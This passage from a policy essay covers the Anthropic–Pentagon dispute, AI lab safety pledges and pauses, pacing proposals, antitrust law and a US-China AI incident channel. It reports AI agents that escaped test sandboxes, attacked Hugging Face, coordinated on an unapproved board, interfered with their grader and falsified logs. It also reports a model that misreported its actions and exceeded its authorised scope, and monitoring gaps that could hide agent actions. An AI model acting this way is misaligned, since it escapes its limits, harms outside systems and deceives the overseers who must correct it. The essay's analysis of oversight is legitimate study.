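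A weapon that chose its own targets could therefore pass the review and be lawful. Anthropic's limit would still have barred the use of Claude in such a weapon, but OpenAI's clause might have allowed the use of its models. The directive is also only a policy, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. OpenAI said its contract fixed the standards in force when it signed, so that later changes could not loosen them, but those standards already permitted some autonomous weapons.

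OpenAI relied more on engineering. It would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep cleared staff involved. Supplying models only through the cloud excludes some weapons, because a drone that has lost its data link can't use a model in a distant data centre. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangements as "safety theater". Yet the arrangements seem to have left OpenAI with more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude, even though the department had justified its ban by warning that a supplier might interfere.

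### The supplier's case and the government's

On weapons, Anthropic argued, as any manufacturer could, that a firm shouldn't sell a product for conditions in which it knows the product fails. A more reliable Claude would weaken this argument, since it rests on what today's models can do. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it, so it could also find the failures. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the company's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

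The surveillance limit is harder to defend on grounds of expertise, because it concerns what the law ought to be. Anthropic's engineers know more about Claude than Congress does, but that gives them no special right to decide how much a government may learn about its citizens. The company can reply that it was deciding only whether to take part in the surveillance.

The department's principle is that voters choose the people who direct the armed forces, and the law limits what those people may do. A supplier that adds its own limits takes some of that authority without answering to voters. The department also denied wanting the disputed uses. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's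 limits would have prevented little that the department wanted to do. But "involvement" is as vague here as in the understanding Trump and Xi later reached in Shenzhen, and a spokesman's statement is not binding.

The department's best practical argument is that soldiers need to know in advance what their software will do, and it was unclear exactly what Anthropic's limits covered. A ship under attack by dozens of drones may have to let its guns choose targets within seconds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. No commander could call Anthropic for permission in the middle of a battle, but Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

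Thayer (2026), who supports the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic accepted that the department could buy elsewhere. The courts therefore had to decide whether the government could do more than stop buying from Anthropic.

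### Two laws, two rulings

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures on 26 March. Lin (2026) stated that the department did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

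Both courts later gave full rulings. They differed partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious tampering or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious tampering, data extraction or other manipulation |
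| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

The Washington majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government dislikes. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

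Anthropic kept Claude out of weapons because the model was unpredictable, but that unpredictability also became an argument for the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so the same argument would apply equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

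The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, in violation of the First Amendment. The Washington majority saw a contract dispute, and noted that the department had kept dealing with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. Michael's memo supports Lin's reading, since it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, and Anthropic would have missed the deadline even if it had refused without saying anything in public.

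On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided as of 20 November. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

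Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. In an interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. That doesn't match the undisputed facts in the California case, where only the two limits remained.

### When another supplier fills the order

A military that wants a model for some purpose needs only one capable supplier to agree. If each of five suppliers independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Hegseth's January order makes refusal even less likely, because every supplier that wants a contract has to accept any lawful use.

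Anthropic had some leverage at first, because the department had no other cleared supplier. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that American forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That leverage was bound to shrink as the department brought in other models, so the refusal could delay the department by some months at most. The refusal could also make the same use more dangerous if the replacement were less reliable than Claude.

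The refusal may have done more good by making the issue public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, and OpenAI took care to announce limits on the same two subjects. OpenAI might have asked for those limits anyway, but a company that signs a military contract while a rival is suffering for its limits will find it harder to stay silent about its own.

Only the limit on weapons contributes to a global public good. People in any country where American forces might fight are safer if those forces don't use an unreliable model to choose targets, and so are countries that a mistaken attack could draw into a war. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and Anthropic's terms permitted intelligence work on foreigners.

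Other countries would welcome the first limit, but they have no say in American procurement. The US government would bear any military disadvantage from the limit and receive only part of the benefit, so it had reason to resist. It could also make restraint expensive for the supplier. Anthropic told the court that the government's full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the contract was worth. Anthropic still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, though Lin's injunction had blocked many of the measures since the spring. A smaller firm that depended on defence contracts might not have survived long enough to win in court. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and contractors.

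If Congress wrote the limits into law, no supplier could win the contract by dropping them. That would also answer the objection that a vendor should not set them. But the law would bind only American forces. Officials who expect China to field weapons the law prohibits would have a reason to oppose it unless China accepted the same limits. A Chinese company that wanted to hold its own government to similar limits would have far less room than an American one to refuse in public or to sue.

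## Company pledges and pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised in writing to hold back from dangerous AI development under certain conditions, and each has since dropped or weakened its promise. Both paused some of their training in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Each company paused on its own to make repairs and restarted within weeks. In September the head of Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down together. A joint slowdown is harder to arrange and might break American competition law.

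### The promises

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it feared the last stage of developing AGI would become a race with no time for safety. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

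If OpenAI acted on this promise, it would remove one team from the race near the end, when developers are probably most tempted to cut corners. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's values were good enough and how close that rival was. The promise also assumes one project is clearly ahead. If two companies are level and each trusts its own values more, each can wait for the other to step aside.

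Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer includes the promise, though the charter was still on the company's website in June. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it. He proposed sharing the technology widely, "for no one to have the ring". On that view, helping a rival finish first would be a mistake however good its values, because a single project would still hold the power.

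OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities, has included this clause ("we may adjust our requirements") since April 2025. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. According to Fortune (2025), the clause drew criticism when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

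The check on overall risk is weaker than it looks, because one firm's adjustment nearly always seems small. In the earlier illustration, nine careful developers and a careless one together had a 33 percent yearly chance of at least one bad release. If one of the nine relaxes its precautions and its risk doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the total rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which the firm might honestly consider negligible. If all nine reason this way and do the same, the total rises to about 45 percent.

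Anthropic made the firmest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran safety procedures. Unlike OpenAI's two clauses, this commitment depended on Anthropic's own safeguards, not on what a rival was doing.

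Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now consists largely of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with provision for outside review. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company has revised the policy often since then and had reached version 3.3 by late May.

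Anthropic's main argument, quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred a flexible policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image is an odd choice, since Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he expected to be tempted.

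Many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now give no weight to any lab's safety commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The damage could extend to the law. GovAI notes that such company policies were a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

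Anthropic is right that a lone pause changes the total risk very little while others carry on. That is a reason to drop the promise, but also a reason to make it conditional instead. A company could promise to pause whenever the other leading developers did, and publish what it would accept as proof. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, a company gives up little by making such a promise, because it would never have to stop alone. Neither OpenAI's two clauses nor Anthropic's original pledge included this condition. OpenAI promised to stop for a better rival and warned that it might relax its requirements for a worse one, but it did not offer to stop alongside an equal.

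### What stopped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 got out, most of them running an unreleased research model. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board and tried to interfere with the system that was grading them.

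The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the agents expected to find some of the test answers at Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, thought they were mainly trying to figure out how the scoring worked. Holland & Knight describes the incident as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI regained control, so this was much less serious than the permanent loss of control that people fear from superintelligence, but the agents did coordinate on a large scale without anyone asking them to.

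The incident led to the first of several pauses, which the table lists as of December 2026. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which feedback on a model's attempts improves its behaviour.

| | What stopped | What carried on | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Customer products and some other research and training | After two weeks |
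| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Other work | After several weeks, for the RL environments |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Customer products, apparently | 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training of the underlying model | Apparently still unreleased |

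OpenAI's first response was broader than the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company then went through the workloads one at a time, restarting some under tighter controls and leaving others off until it had rebuilt them. Engineers isolated risky work from the internet, and monitoring systems began checking far more of the training. Staff are expected to stop the work if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

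On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its next flagship, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it confined Astra to more secure systems. It told readers of its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, over the week after 7 August, the chips it allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The chips it allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

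Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers had found other things to train. The restriction was still worthwhile, because it applied to the model that worried OpenAI most. But a company can stop work on one model and go on training almost as much as before, so a promise to slow progress would have to limit the total. (The July shutdown had a larger effect. It sharply reduced the compute that OpenAI used for RL training while teams rebuilt their systems.)

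On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards strong enough for release. The company had restarted its largest run four days earlier but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. As evidence that Astra was safer, it described a test based on the July incident. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden targets in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and a model that behaves well on it may still cause a different accident.

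The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less reliable. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Although OpenAI shelved the release, it intended to keep training the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

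OpenAI was already in another pause when it shelved the model. In September one of its research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but the company found no easy escape route that they could also have hidden from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

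Outsiders could check only part of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

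In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August, six months after dropping its pledge to pause, it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* how it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Both companies stopped some work when their safeguards fell short, much as Anthropic's old policy would have required. But they did so after accidents had exposed the problem, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The repairs made each company's systems safer, but its competitors did not have to do anything.

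### Proposals to slow down together

In July, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called for more than separate pauses. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up", but did not ask for a moratorium. His two main reasons for acting now were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, so that each generation arrives sooner after the last.

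Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out what he proposed. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check whether staff follow the safety rules, report incidents and examine models during training. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. Last would come coordination with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder. (The United States and China did agree on a channel for AI incidents later that month.)

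Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse any specific policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of them appears to have committed to a particular limit on training.

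Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would help against criminals who misuse released models, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal tests, mostly with an unreleased model.

Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down either, but they could make a later agreement easier to verify. They could tell competitors whether the company had kept to a limit without revealing its algorithms, like the neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggest for arms control. Competitors would have to trust the evaluators, and *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions whether they could, since METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The article also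 reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A rival that wanted to distrust a favourable report could point to these ties, though they don't show that any evaluator has been lenient. Companies could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose who inspects whom.

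Amodei did not expect voluntary action to be enough. In the same essay he called regulation of all American frontier companies the best method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In November he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken towards them. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, including whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

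On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay, which lasted months, supports his view that a company can hold back without an agreement, but it doesn't resolve Amodei's worry about companies that choose not to.

Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, sounded less confident in an essay he posted on X on 22 November. Two days earlier, a mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with help from Anthropic's Claude. Wang took this as a sign that AI would soon automate its own research, which he considered less intellectually demanding than such a proof. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying it was "hard to imagine"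 humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", though The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on it.

A day later, Wang was slightly more specific. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes his follow-up post, in which he said that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their compute to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. An auditor could at least try to measure that share, but limiting it doesn't limit the amount of compute used for self-improvement. If a company uses 20 percent of its chips for self-improvement and then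 doubles its number of chips, it doubles the effort without changing the percentage. Companies could also disagree about which work counts, since the same coding agent may help one engineer fix a product and another design the next model.

Wang also mentioned what he called the "SI Accords". Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves under the accord, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

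The accord covers more of the leading American companies than any earlier promise did. But its reported terms concern how a company supervises itself, and none limits what a company may train or how fast, so a company could comply fully while racing as hard as it could. If a company broke its word, the others could criticise it, or they could stop complying themselves, which would make everyone less safe. An auditor might still be useful if its findings went to the other signatories, because a company considering a slowdown would then know more about what its rivals were doing.

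### Why competitors keep going

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. The company was preparing to go public and was telling investors that it could address a market worth more than $30 trillion. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its expansion. Investors pay so much for shares in these companies because they expect much more capable products, and a long pause would give them reason to doubt that those products are coming.

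A pause is also expensive, because a company has to go on paying for its data centres and staff, and its customers may move to a competitor with a newer model. OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for research. If all companies had to do the same monitoring, none would gain this advantage.

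Anthropic's flotation in November may have made a slowdown harder. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to their company among the legal risks of a pacing agreement, and shareholders might sue if they thought the directors had given up a lead. Anthropic has some protection as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's business has the same legal form, but such companies still need investors to keep funding them.

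Even companies willing to hold back have reason to doubt one another. OpenAI left its charter promise out of its new principles, and Anthropic changed its policy when competition grew. A rival can see whether a company releases a model but not what it trains in private. OpenAI's figures show that a company can move chips from one project to another within days. An agreement to delay releases would therefore be fairly easy to check, but checking an agreement to slow research would require the embedded evaluators to report on total compute as well as on individual models.

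An American agreement would also not bind developers abroad. Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's essay. Alberto quotes the Global Times, which called it an attempt "to curb China’s Al development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That reaction makes Chinese companies less likely to slow down in return. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are far enough ahead for American companies to slow down without losing their lead over China. If he is right, there is room for a modest delay now, but there will be less as others catch up. Companies that release their models openly may also benefit, since anybody can go on developing a model after its maker has stopped.

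Trump rejected the slowdown outright. He could have offered companies a rule that applies to all of them and a penalty for breaking it, which they can't provide for one another. His refusal left them to seek their own agreement, and American law restricts what they can agree to.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could look like an agreement to limit output or slow innovation. The government could prosecute or sue, and private parties who proved that the agreement had harmed them could recover three times their losses. A company that pauses on its own avoids this risk because it has made no agreement with its competitors, but pausing alone also puts it at the greatest disadvantage.

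The companies would presumably reply that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to discuss fees with customers until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to shoddy work and unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim. An agreement on shared safety tests would have a better chance, since a court could weigh its benefits against any harm to competition.

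The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together. Courts have to weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harms, and partners who notify the government can limit the damages they might have to pay. Holland & Knight consider this protection only partial. It is more useful to laboratories that want to study safety together than to those that want to agree to do less research.

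Regulators have been more encouraging about sharing information than about limiting output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". By the same reasoning, laboratories could probably warn each other about an escaped agent or a flaw in a common safety test. The statement is much less reassuring for companies that want to delay their next models together. Companies also have less official guidance since the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Holland & Knight recommend involving the government early and suggest that Congress may need to create a safe harbour, a category of agreements exempt from the antitrust laws.

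Large AI companies have asked for an exemption from these laws. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers, who could not afford heavy regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to train could easily start discussing prices, or set a safety standard that only they can meet. Congress could lower this risk by limiting the exemption to training and testing, requiring officials to attend the talks, and having the exemption expire unless lawmakers renewed it. Limits on pace could also leave out newcomers working well below the frontier.

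Companies would not need an antitrust exemption if Congress set the limits, because each would be obeying the law and would not have to agree on anything with its rivals. They can also lobby for such a law together, because the courts generally protect joint appeals to government from antitrust claims. This gives Amodei a legal reason to prefer regulation, besides his point about companies that won't cooperate. But Congress would have to pass the law, and Trump could veto it.

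## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Trump rejected a general slowdown in September 2026, but the same month he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for AI incidents. The talks have started, but the channel was still a plan in November, and neither government had said publicly what would count as an incident or who would answer the other side's calls. Nothing in the agreement limits what a company or an army may build. The agreement could still help restraint indirectly, by keeping each side from mistaking an accident for an attack and by letting each see how worried the other is.

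### Two texts from one summit

The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
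|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text, however, uses only "AI". Both terms refer to AI in general, so the two texts cover the same events.

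The Americans had pushed for the channel. At talks the weekend before the summit, they proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led this first round. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump had lower ambitions, writing before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

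### What exists so far

Bessent went further than the September texts in a speech at a New York gala on 10 November, described in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the governments were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

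Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached the understanding on military decisions that Bessent later described. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no further details.

| | Status in late November 2026 |
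|---|---|
| Dialogue | One round held in September, another planned for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, still being set up on 10 November |
| Exchange of testing practice | Expected by Bessent, absent from the September texts |
| Joint guardrails | Announced by Trump without details |

The date of 27 November comes from United Daily News, which says both governments had confirmed it. It is unclear whether that round took place. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

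### How a warning would travel

Someone has to notice an incident before they can warn others about it, and the company responsible may not be the first to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably behind it.

The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Those rules would have to require fast reporting. A 2025 California law gives large developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and the reports go to a state office, not the federal government.

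Next, a national agency compares the report with a threshold both countries have agreed on. If the incident meets the threshold, the agency contacts a named counterpart in the other country. Triolo thinks this would take dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The counterpart then has to warn whoever runs the affected system, perhaps a hospital or a power company.

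The process also has to work in reverse. If the power company finds the intruder first, its government needs to be able to ask the other government whose it is, and that government needs a quick way to ask every large developer. Even then there may be no answer, because anyone can download an open model and run an agent on it from a third country without the model's maker or either government knowing.

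### An American agent in a Chinese power grid

Suppose an AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it and enters the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. It copies passwords and explores the network but damages nothing. Soldiers preparing to cut off the power would begin in much the same way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raised a case like this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He found it unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway".

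Chinese officials would have to believe that the agent came from a company, that nobody had ordered it into the grid, that the Americans had admitted everything it did, and that the Americans could stop it. The last claim is the easiest to check, because Chinese engineers can see whether the activity ends when the Americans said it would. But that shows only that the Americans control the agent, which would also be true in a deliberate attack. The company's logs are weak evidence too, because a government could falsify them. The agent could also have done so itself. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

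A list of every route the agent used and every password it took would be more convincing. An innocent company would lose fairly little by handing over the list, while an attacker would lose access it had worked to get. But an attacker could still keep one route secret. Chinese specialists would also learn something from an honest list about what the agent can do, so the company and its government may hesitate to send it. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between openness and secrecy in arms inspections.

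Timing matters at least as much as content. Say Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely before any call. Let *a* be the chance that Washington would call after an accident and *b* the chance that it would call, pretending there had been an accident, after ordering an attack. Once the call comes, the probability of an accident is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the call comes before the Chinese have found the agent, *b* is tiny, because an attacker wants to stay hidden. With *a* at 60 percent (the company may not have noticed yet) and *b* at 2 percent, the call raises the probability of an accident from 50 to about 97 percent. If the call comes after they have found the agent, an attacker has good reason to call and claim an accident. With *a* at 95 percent and *b* at 80 percent, the probability rises only to 54 percent. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers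 an early call would be stronger evidence of an accident than a late one.

More suspicious officials, who initially thought an attack four times as likely as an accident, would end up at 88 percent after the early call and 23 percent after the late one.

Silence would also make the Chinese more suspicious. On the first set of figures, if they find the agent and nobody has called, the chance that it was an accident falls from 50 to 29 percent. If the company simply hadn't noticed, as OpenAI hadn't in July, its government would look guilty. A channel without good detection and quick reporting at home could therefore make some accidents more dangerous than having no channel.

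### What counts as an incident

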